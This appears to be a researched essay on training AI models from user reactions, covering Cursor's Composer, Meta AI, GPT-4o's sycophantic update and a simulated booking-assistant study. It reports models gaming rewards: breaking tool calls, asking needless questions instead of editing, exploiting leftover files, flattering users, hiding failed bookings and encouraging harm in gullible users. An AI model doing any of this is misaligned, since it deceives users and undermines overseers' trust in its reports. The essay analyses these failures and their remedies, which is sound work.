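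Training can produce this behavior without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as something the model figured out and did deliberately. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a broken call ends the attempt. On a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time, a proper attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so training makes proper attempts less likely. Broken calls are missing from the data, so training never directly makes them less likely. They gain some of the probability that proper attempts lose, as with Tab's option of showing nothing. On a task with an 80% success rate, a proper attempt earns 0.6 on average, so training makes proper attempts more likely and broken calls lose probability. The model ends up breaking calls on the tasks it would probably have failed.

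The missing data also make the agent look better. If half of all tasks are hard, an agent that always makes a proper attempt completes 55% of tasks and earns an average reward of 0.1. An agent that makes broken tool calls on every hard task completes only 40%, yet its average reward over the remaining examples is 0.6.

Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call is penalized as heavily as a failed attempt, any attempt with some chance of success is better than a broken call. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem. A count of failed calls could have revealed it, because such a count includes the sessions that the training data left out. Heule and Katz describe a count of this kind. Cursor sorts tool errors by cause, including invalid arguments, and alerts its engineers when the errors for a tool and model rise well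 above their usual level.

Discarding other kinds of failed attempts can create the same loophole. Some developers exclude attempts that exceed the maximum length. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, cites work in which this exclusion made outputs lengthen too quickly. That would be expected from the mechanism above, because a failing attempt that runs past the limit avoids its penalty. The team saw no benefit from the exclusion in small trials and left overlong attempts in the data for Composer 2.

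### Questions in place of risky edits

The second hack was subtler. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could receive a bad reward for code it wrote but not for code it didn't write.

A small model shows why. Let an edit succeed with probability p. A good edit earns a, a bad one costs b, and a question earns 0. The expected reward for editing is

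ap − b(1 − p) = (a + b)p − b,

which is negative whenever p < b/(a + b). Below that cutoff, the agent gets a higher reward by asking. If a bad edit costs as much as a good one earns, the agent asks when its chance of success is under 50%. If a bad edit costs three times as much, it asks when the chance is under 75%. Cursor's Tab has a cutoff of the same form, below which the model shows nothing. For a completion tool, though, showing nothing settles the matter, because the programmer simply continues to type. After a question from Composer, the work is still undone.

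Jackson and colleagues want some of this caution, since the agent should clarify ambiguous requests and avoid over-eager editing. But they report that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive "never reverses", and that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had not intervened.

In the simple model, the agent should keep editing wherever p is above the cutoff, so its editing rate shouldn't fall indefinitely unless good edits earn almost nothing. As a approaches zero, b/(a + b) approaches 1, and a question scores higher than an edit however likely the edit is to succeed. A reward based mostly on signs of trouble, such as undone edits and complaints, would have this effect. Cursor has not published the quirk, so this is a guess.

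Jackson and colleagues say they found this problem by monitoring the share of responses that contained edits and seeing it fall. They then changed the reward function, in a way they don't specify, and the share stabilized.

### What a question is worth

If free questions are the problem, the obvious remedy is to charge for them. With a charge of c for each question or extra turn, the agent asks only when (a + b)p − b < −c, or

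p < (b − c)/(a + b).

The cutoff falls as the charge rises. Once c reaches b, the agent never asks, even when its edit is certain to fail.

A charge reduces the number of questions without improving the choice of when to ask. That choice depends on how much the answer would help. Let q be the chance of success after the user has answered, and t the trouble it costs her to answer. A question followed by an edit is worth (a + b)q − b − t, which is more than an immediate edit is worth when

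(a + b)(q − p) > t.

The table applies both rewards to three invented tasks, with a = b = 1 and t = 0.1. The last column follows from the inequality.

| Task | p | q | If a question earns 0 | If a question costs 0.3 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very vague request | 0.4 | 0.9 | Ask | Edit | Ask |
| Slightly vague request | 0.6 | 0.95 | Edit | Edit | Ask |
| Clear request, hard bug | 0.4 | 0.4 | Ask | Edit | Edit |

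Each reward gets only one task right. With the charge, the agent stops asking about the very vague request, although a question there is worth 0.7 and an immediate edit −0.2. No other charge would get all three tasks right, because p is 0.4 in both the first row and the last. A reward that depends only on the immediate result treats these two tasks identically, and they call for opposite actions. (For the hard bug, the agent would do better still to tell the user that it will probably fail.)

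To get all three right, training has to credit the question for the edit that follows it. This is difficult for a system that learns from single reactions, because the user's answer, the second edit and her reaction to that edit may come much later.

### Why chat models ask too few questions

Researchers have mostly found the opposite fault in chat models, which tend to guess what the user meant when they should ask. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2023) studied grounding acts, such as clarifying questions, which people use to check that they understand each other. The researchers tested preference optimization, which trains a model to produce whichever of two responses a judge prefers. Grounding acts became rarer with every starting model and training algorithm they tried.

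They also looked for a cause in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of such comparisons. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones, a difference far too large to be chance. However, the search counted every question, including polite ones at the end of an answer, and a language model made UltraFeedback's judgments. The finding shows that the training data discouraged questions, but it is weaker evidence that users dislike them.

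The ask-or-act model explains how both faults can arise. Composer's questions carried no penalty, while its bad edits carried a large one. When a judge compares two single replies, a question is penalized because it gives her nothing to use yet, while the other reply offers an answer. A wrong guess may be penalized only slightly if it looks plausible. In the model's terms, c is large and b is small, and once c exceeds b the best policy is never to ask.

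In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tested the remedy of crediting a response for its later result. For ambiguous factual questions, they simulated different users' replies to a clarifying question, had the model answer each user, and based the preference on those answers. Models trained this way recovered users' intended answers about 5% better than models trained on ordinary preferences. They also became somewhat better at judging when a question was unnecessary, which they would not learn from a flat bonus for asking.

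*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer tasks, such as writing a document. The method simulates several further turns after each candidate reply and rewards the reply for how the conversation turns out, minus a penalty for length, which is a proxy for the user's time. This reward corresponds to including both q and t. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. This is stronger evidence than a score from simulated users, because the people judging the result had no part in the training.

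Coding agents have much to gain from asking good questions. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues removed details from software problems and let agents ask a simulated user for them. The answers improved the agents' work considerably, but the agents were poor at telling which problems lacked details. Real requests lack details too. The median task description in CursorBench, which Cursor draws from its own engineers' sessions, has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that the *Composer 2 Technical Report* examines.

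By 2026 Cursor was testing for both faults. The report lists one evaluation of how the model responds to ambiguous prompts and another of whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. A third measures how well it handles user interruptions. An agent that asked about everything might do well on the second, so the company needs to consider the evaluation results alongside the editing rate.

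### Who catches a hack

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit a flaw at any step from recording a click to calculating the reward. Their two cases give little support to their claim that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. Cursor found the needless questions through monitoring, and the post mentions no user complaints about them. Cursor was also discarding the examples with broken calls, where users had most reason to be unhappy.

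A single user also can't easily notice either hack. If Composer asks her which date format she wants, she can't know that last week's version would have made the edit without asking. The change is visible only to someone who counts edits across thousands of sessions.

Counting and inspection also expose workarounds in simulations. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs, had the model rewrite them, and checked the results with the programs' existing tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered the form of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found and diagnosed these workarounds with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

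These cases support a narrower version of the claim. An agent asked to rebuild a deleted feature may find the answer if someone left it accessible, but there is no hidden answer to find when a developer wants a new feature. Live work removes that kind of cheating but introduces other kinds, which harm customers until someone notices.

Both published live hacks changed something easy to count, but an agent that overstated its success might not. If it falsely reported that the tests had passed, its edits might stay in the code for weeks while the counts of edits and tool errors looked normal. Keep Rate would catch some of these cases if it were measured after an interval long enough for the bug to surface. Neither Cursor post gives the interval, and a five-hour training cycle leaves little time to wait.

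### Composer 2 and its successors

Cursor did more work on the reward itself for its later models. During Composer 2's simulated training, staff watched for new habits and added rewards or penalties to discourage them. For example, the model had started to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes used only the terminal, ignoring its other tools. Cursor also penalized it for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

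Composer 2 also pays an explicit price for effort. Its reward includes the penalty

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − m) − 1] / [k(1 − m)],

where x is a weighted total of the text in the attempt, the tool calls and the turns, and k and m set the curve. The price of a little more effort is (1 + kx)^(−m), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the attempt gets longer. With k = 1 and m = 1/2, the first unit costs 0.83 and the hundredth about 0.10. The aim is to make the model quick on easy tasks while leaving it room to think on hard ones. Where a clarifying question adds a turn, however, the penalty works like the charge c, and it is steepest on short tasks. The evaluation on ambiguous prompts is a sensible companion to it.

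For Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed the difficulty of tracing a reward to individual mistakes. One call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid ones barely changes the final reward, so the model learns little from it. Cursor now inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that step. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This corrects the mistake whatever the user thought of the session, so training relies less on user reactions. Cursor also applied the method to coding style and communication.

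It is unclear how much Cursor still trains on live reactions. Cassano said shortly after Composer 2's release that the company was doing so. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that by November 30 the product had become Grok Build, though it kept its agent harness. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about the first model it trained jointly with SpaceX's AI unit, says the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, among them users' interactions with agents. A model can learn how developers work from such records without being rewarded for their reactions. The announcement describes reinforcement learning only in constructed environments, and neither Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* nor its *Presentamos Grok 4.7* mentions real-time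 RL.

The Grok 4.5 announcement also discloses that an earlier copy of Cursor's own code accidentally entered the training data. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, one of the tests that Composer's updates had to pass before release. Cursor left the CursorBench score out of its results and removed the data for future models. A test can therefore stop being independent of the training data even when nobody optimizes for it.

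Cursor weighted Grok 4.7's training toward problems that take many hours. A user cannot react to the result of an eight-hour run within a five-hour cycle, so Cassano expects that the cycle will have to lengthen. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. The user will also have seen less of how the agent produced it, and will depend more on the agent's own report.

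## Chat models trained on user reactions at Meta and OpenAI

Cursor has not published Composer's reward, so outsiders cannot see how the agent changed as the company optimized it harder for user signals. Meta has published figures on this kind of change for its chatbot, Meta AI, and OpenAI has explained how a similar reward contributed to a ChatGPT update that it withdrew. Both companies trained on reactions such as hearts and thumbs, which are closer to explicit feedback than to implicit signals, but they measured the results on live users. Reactions also share a weakness with accepted edits, because both record a user's impression at that moment.

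### Choosing the heart

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply and select a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of the model's messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) say they chose this rare signal because Meta has enough users to collect it in large numbers, it is clearly positive, and it correlates with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up.

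This is weak evidence for using hearts as a reward. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. The predicted effect is also small. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts, and Meta's most successful version later raised the rate by only 0.028 percentage points. By the same regression, that would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

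Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Of the million training examples, 100,000 had hearts. Meta AI usually has to send about 100 million messages to receive 100,000 hearts. P[Love] ranked a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. However, it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. The researchers therefore expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

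They also tested whether P[Love] could predict how a new chat model would change the rate of heart reactions. They took ten earlier versions, none of which Meta had trained directly on the signal, and computed each one's average score on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in A/B tests. With only ten models, the margin of error is wide, roughly 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 is a strong correlation. The researchers recommend using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

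### Three weights on the same reward

To test whether this correlation would hold after training on hearts, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it toward the one a reward model scored highest. Separate reward models covered helpfulness, safety and hearts, and only the weight on hearts differed between versions.

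| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| P[Love] score | | +18% | +33% |
| Hearts from live users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live figures come from an A/B test in which each version answered at least a million prompts. A million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,280 for the aggressive version, so the margins of error are wide. The moderate version's gain could be anywhere from 1% to 19%, and the aggressive version's from 19% to 37%. The true margins are somewhat wider, because one user may send many prompts and the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Each version's increase in P[Love] score falls within its range. The reward model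 therefore continued to predict hearts reasonably well under optimization, and any serious Goodhart effect must come from a gap between hearts and what they were meant to measure.

The helpfulness score shows part of that gap. It comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of replies. Its scale has no natural zero, so percentage changes mean little and differences between scores are more informative. The usual formula for such models gives the chance that an annotator prefers the first of two replies as 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the first reply's score minus the second's. The average score was 1.53 for the baseline and 1.28 for the aggressive version, so s is −0.25, and annotators would prefer the aggressive version's reply about 44% of the time. They would prefer the moderate version's reply, with an average score of 1.46, about 48% of the time. Both versions were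 also slightly less safe, with the violation rate on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies rising from 11.4% to almost 13%.

It is harder to tell whether the extra hearts reflect a benefit to users. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Warmth may be a large part of what people want from those conversations. But Han and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt better afterwards. They also report the A/B results in hearts, not retention, even though retention was the longer-term outcome they had used to justify choosing hearts as the signal.

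### Why the model learned to say goodbye

The aggressive version also said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and did so again after each further line of it. In another example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the reply that scored highly on P[Love] said it had been nice chatting and wished her a wonderful day.

The model picked up the habit of saying goodbye because people often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot is also saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. This is causal Goodhart, because a good conversation had led to both the heart and the goodbye, but the model could produce the goodbye without the good conversation. Follow-up questions keep a conversation open, and both heart-trained versions asked only about half as many of them as the baseline. For instance,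 when a user said that her day was going badly, the higher-scoring reply no longer ended by asking what was on her mind.

P[Love] could not easily learn the difference because each message came with only one reply, as with Composer's live requests. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping one reply at random from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining replies was only 3% less accurate than one trained on full pairs. But the test left out the difficulty that mattered, because random selection made every prompt equally likely to appear with a preferred or a rejected reply, whereas in Meta's data a heart depends heavily on the conversation before it.

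Goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. They rose by about 2 percentage points, and if each one received twice the average number of hearts, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from the warmer tone and from other ways of closing a conversation, so a filter that removed the word "bye" would leave most of the change in place. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. In a weighted sum, enough predicted hearts can make up for an unhelpful reply, but a minimum helpfulness score would prevent this.

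*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chat models in live use, reports the same bias in thumbs-up ratings, which users also tended to give at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did react to the concrete answer that followed, so a reward model trained on those reactions preferred long answers over clarifying questions. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could score well by recognizing the task instead of judging the reply. After a failed experiment, the researchers stopped using such models as a direct reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This optimizes less strongly for thumbs-up, but the biases remain in the ranking.

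### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

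OpenAI's first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI does not describe that signal or say how it weighted the rewards.

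Simple arithmetic shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose that a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on the thumbs reward. If w is the weight of the thumbs reward relative to the primary one, flattery changes the total by

0.5w − 0.2,

which is negative as long as w is below 0.4. A change that raises w from 0 to 0.25 leaves flattery unprofitable. So does a second change of the same size on its own. With both, w is 0.5, and training starts to favor flattery.

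Training on user reactions can make a model more sycophantic even if users don't prefer flattery on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) includes a proof that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those with the highest reward. For example, suppose a fifth of a model's replies are flattering and users either love or hate them, so half fall in the best-rated quarter of all replies and half in the worst-rated quarter. The flattering replies may have no higher an average rating than the others, but they make up 40% of the best quarter, so training the model to imitate only that quarter would double its share of flattering replies.

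### Why the tests looked good

Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests and an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and usage patterns. The thumbs ratings were also part of the reward, so they were not a held-out signal, and nothing else in the test exposed the flattery. The automated evaluations also looked good. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured it.

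OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. The company chose the favorable numbers over their impressions and later called that the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less forgiving account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the version too eager to continue the conversation and to validate the user. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. If so, the experts had identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI's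 postmortem suggests.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release tests and planned an optional early phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it directly. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The first change is probably the most valuable, because it lets people overrule a metric that training has already pushed up. Long-term satisfaction still has to be measured through a proxy, and the obvious proxy has its own problems.

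### Return visits as a release criterion

That proxy is whether people come back. A return visit is an implicit signal, unlike a thumbs-up, and it had already played a part in the April release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. Engineers had made many candidates for the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. OpenAI released the version that stood out in the A/B test, which staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

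OpenAI defends the measure by arguing that people return to a product because it is useful. That is a reasonable explanation when someone wants help with spreadsheets, but people also return out of loneliness or habit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their troubles may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it. Either way, a company can't count increased use as a benefit without checking who is using the product more and why.

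The rollback left the earlier effects of user signals in place. OpenAI returned to GG, a March version that Hill and Valentino-DeVries include among the sycophantic ones, to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding. A Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reproduced by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, traced the use of these signals further back. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions with a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' replies, and brought in noticeably more daily users. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

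OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback does not have too much influence. But the commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, sent staff a list of goals that included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Two months later, in a memo that the Journal obtained, chief executive Sam Altman called for "better use of user signals".

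Many users disagreed that GPT-4o had been a mistake. When OpenAI replaced it with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI set a final retirement date of February 13, 2026. By then 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. A preference that lasts through a year of use is better evidence than a quick thumbs-up, and a company that overrides it is deciding for adults what is good for them. But such a preference doesn't show whether the model helps people or whether they have come to depend on it. In June 2026, 42 US state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

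### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published ratings of its own chatbot's riskiest conversations, which neither Meta nor OpenAI has done. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. For instance, Claude confirmed some users' beliefs that someone was persecuting them, and wrote complete messages for others to send to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they analyzed.

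The researchers studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average interaction. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across topics, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more generously doesn't fully explain it.

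Ratings fell when users became aware of the harm. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told Claude that they regretted it, writing for example "it wasn't me". Interactions with signs that users had acted against their values in this way received far fewer thumbs-up than average. But where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they did not know it was false. For a company training on these ratings, this is worse than a failure that gets no rating, because the failed conversation enters the data as a positive example.

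The study has limits that affect this interpretation. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The classifier mostly detected potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude favors disempowering replies, as users do. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. This reward model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Selecting by its scores did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The other goals apparently offset most of the preference for these replies in raw user ratings, which fits OpenAI's belief that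 its primary reward had restrained sycophancy. But they do not make the reward model favor less disempowering replies, so a company that adds a strong reward for user approval could easily raise the rate.

### Catching the problem before or after release

Han and colleagues noticed the repeated goodbyes during their experiment by reading replies from the three versions. The A/B results alone would have favored the version with the worst habit, because it received the most hearts. After seeing the goodbyes, Meta's researchers limited the weight they were willing to give to hearts. OpenAI's staff had also read their model's replies before release and disliked them, but the company put more weight on good metrics than on its experts' doubts, and withdrew the update only after the public complained. The companies therefore differed mainly in how much weight they gave to what their staff found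 by reading replies.

Meta's problem was also easier to diagnose, because the researchers had changed only one weight and so knew what had caused the new behavior. OpenAI had combined several changes in one update and could offer only an early assessment of which ones mattered. Answering a greeting with a goodbye is also an obvious error, whereas a flattering reply can seem like good service to the user.

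Even Meta's reading of the conversations missed some changes in behavior. Han and colleagues recorded no visible reward hacking in the moderate version and considered it a healthy balance, but it said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. Its goodbyes were not repetitive enough to stand out to someone reading a single conversation.

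## A simulated booking assistant that learned to hide failed bookings

Users of Meta AI and ChatGPT could read everything they were reacting to. An agent does part of its work through tools whose output the user never sees, so it can report a success that did not happen and get a good rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behavior in a controlled experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets.

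### A booking tool that always fails

In each conversation, the user asks for a booking and supplies the details. The assistant calls its booking tool, which returns an error that the user cannot see. The assistant then replies, and a second language model, playing the user, rates the reply. Replies that admit the error tend to get poor ratings.

Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned not to mention the error to the user. Often it claimed that the booking had gone through. In other conversations, it cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In others, it asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book.

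Honesty earns less here because the user's annoyance about the failed booking falls on the reply that reveals it. Let s be the rating for a claim of success that the user believes, h the rating for an honest report of failure, and u the rating for a false claim that she sees through. If she discovers a false claim with probability d before she rates it, the claim earns (1 − d)s + du on average. That is more than honesty earns when

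d < (s − h)/(s − u).

Suppose users rate a false claim they believe at 8, an honest report of failure at 3, and a false claim they detect at 1. Training then favors the false claim unless users detect at least 5/7 (about 71%) of such claims before rating. In the simulation they had no way to detect them. A real traveler will find out when the hotel has no room for her, but that may be weeks after she rated the conversation. A company could collect ratings later, so that users detect more false claims in time, or stop counting honest reports of failure against the assistant. If honest reports scored 6 instead of 3, users would need to detect only about 29% of false claims.

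The researchers also had some models write private notes before replying, which the models had not done during training. One user wanted to fly from San Francisco to Bali but worried about the monkeys at the temples, and the flight search failed. The original model wrote in its notes that it would apologize for the error. The trained model wrote a plan to reply about Bali's beaches and jungles, and added, "Mentioning the error is not helpful." When it wrote notes first, the trained model no longer invented booking details, but it still did not mention the error.

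### From ratings to a new model

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that already had safety training. In most of the experiments, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues wanted labels like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that companies collect, but the simulated users were bad at giving feedback as rarely as real users do. So they labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. These labels represent explicit feedback, but an implicit signal would have the same weakness, since a user who wrongly believes she has a booking will probably thank the assistant and leave.

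They trained the assistant with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). Many methods of training on preferences need two replies to the same prompt, but KTO needs only one reply and a label, which is what companies usually have. For each labeled reply, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a reference model. KTO minimizes the average of

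1 − σ(fβ(r − z)), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v).

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, z measures how far the model has moved from the reference model overall, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in r. Training can lower the loss by making replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. Because σ flattens at both ends, a reply whose probability has already changed a lot has little further effect.

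The updated model then held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the cycle repeated. The data were therefore on-policy, as in Cursor's training of Composer. The researchers continued until ratings stopped rising, then evaluated the highest-rated version, which a company would probably have released. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Models that imitated only the best-rated conversations learned more slowly but became more harmful too, which suggests that KTO itself was not the cause.

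Three other environments used the same procedure.

| Environment | The user's situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political-questions | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

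### When only 2% of users reward harmful replies

In a recorded talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll points out that every user in the booking environment is open to deception, because none of them can see the tool calls. It is much less plausible that every user is vulnerable in therapy-talk, because many people who ask for help with an addiction want a chatbot to discourage them. Williams and colleagues therefore ran therapy-talk again with two kinds of user. For a user who overspends, the rating model's instructions stated either that she would like the chatbot to affirm her decision or that she would like it to tell her not to overspend. The researchers call users who want affirmation "gameable".

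When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model still encouraged harmful behavior in those users, while it treated the other 98% appropriately. The share of gameable users barely affected how badly the model treated them.

The model could tell gameable users from the others because each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature keeps. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Encouragement earned high ratings from gameable users and low ratings from the rest, so the model learned to vary its response according to the notes. A model could learn to give short answers to users who prefer them in the same way.

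The model targeted gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up experiment, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target the red group even faster. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

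In these follow-ups, however, half of the users were gameable, which matters when the clues are unreliable. Encouragement raises the expected reward only if the probability that the user is gameable is above a cutoff, as with Composer's choice between editing and asking. The cutoff is 50% if encouragement gains as much with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. Suppose 90% of gameable users and 10% of other users show a certain clue. If half of all users are gameable, a user who shows the clue is gameable with 90% probability, so encouragement raises the expected reward. If only 2% of users are gameable, the probability is 16%, which is below the cutoff. It would then exceed the cutoff only if the clue were very rare among other users. If one in a thousand of them showed it, the probability would be 95%.

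The notes in the 2% experiment were a reliable clue because the researchers had them written to differ between the groups. The result therefore applies best to products that keep detailed records of their users. Where a model has to guess from one short message, the rarity of gameable users gives all users some protection.

When a model has a reliable clue to which users are gameable, the number of those users matters more than their share. In a post with the same title as the paper, the researchers compare this to general knowledge, since a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. If 0.01% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025 were gameable, that would be 50,000 people. Far fewer may be enough, since Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a few hundred ratings from a single malicious user could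 change a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to all users.

### Two remedies and what they taught the model

Williams and colleagues first tried to counteract the feedback by adding public safety data, consisting of good and bad replies, to the training data. In some runs it made up as much as 75% of the total, but harmful behavior fell only slightly in some environments. The safety data probably contains few situations like those in the experiment, so a model can learn good behavior from it and still respond to a gullible user the way it learned to from the ratings.

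The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. The researchers tried a short instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. The filter often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably.

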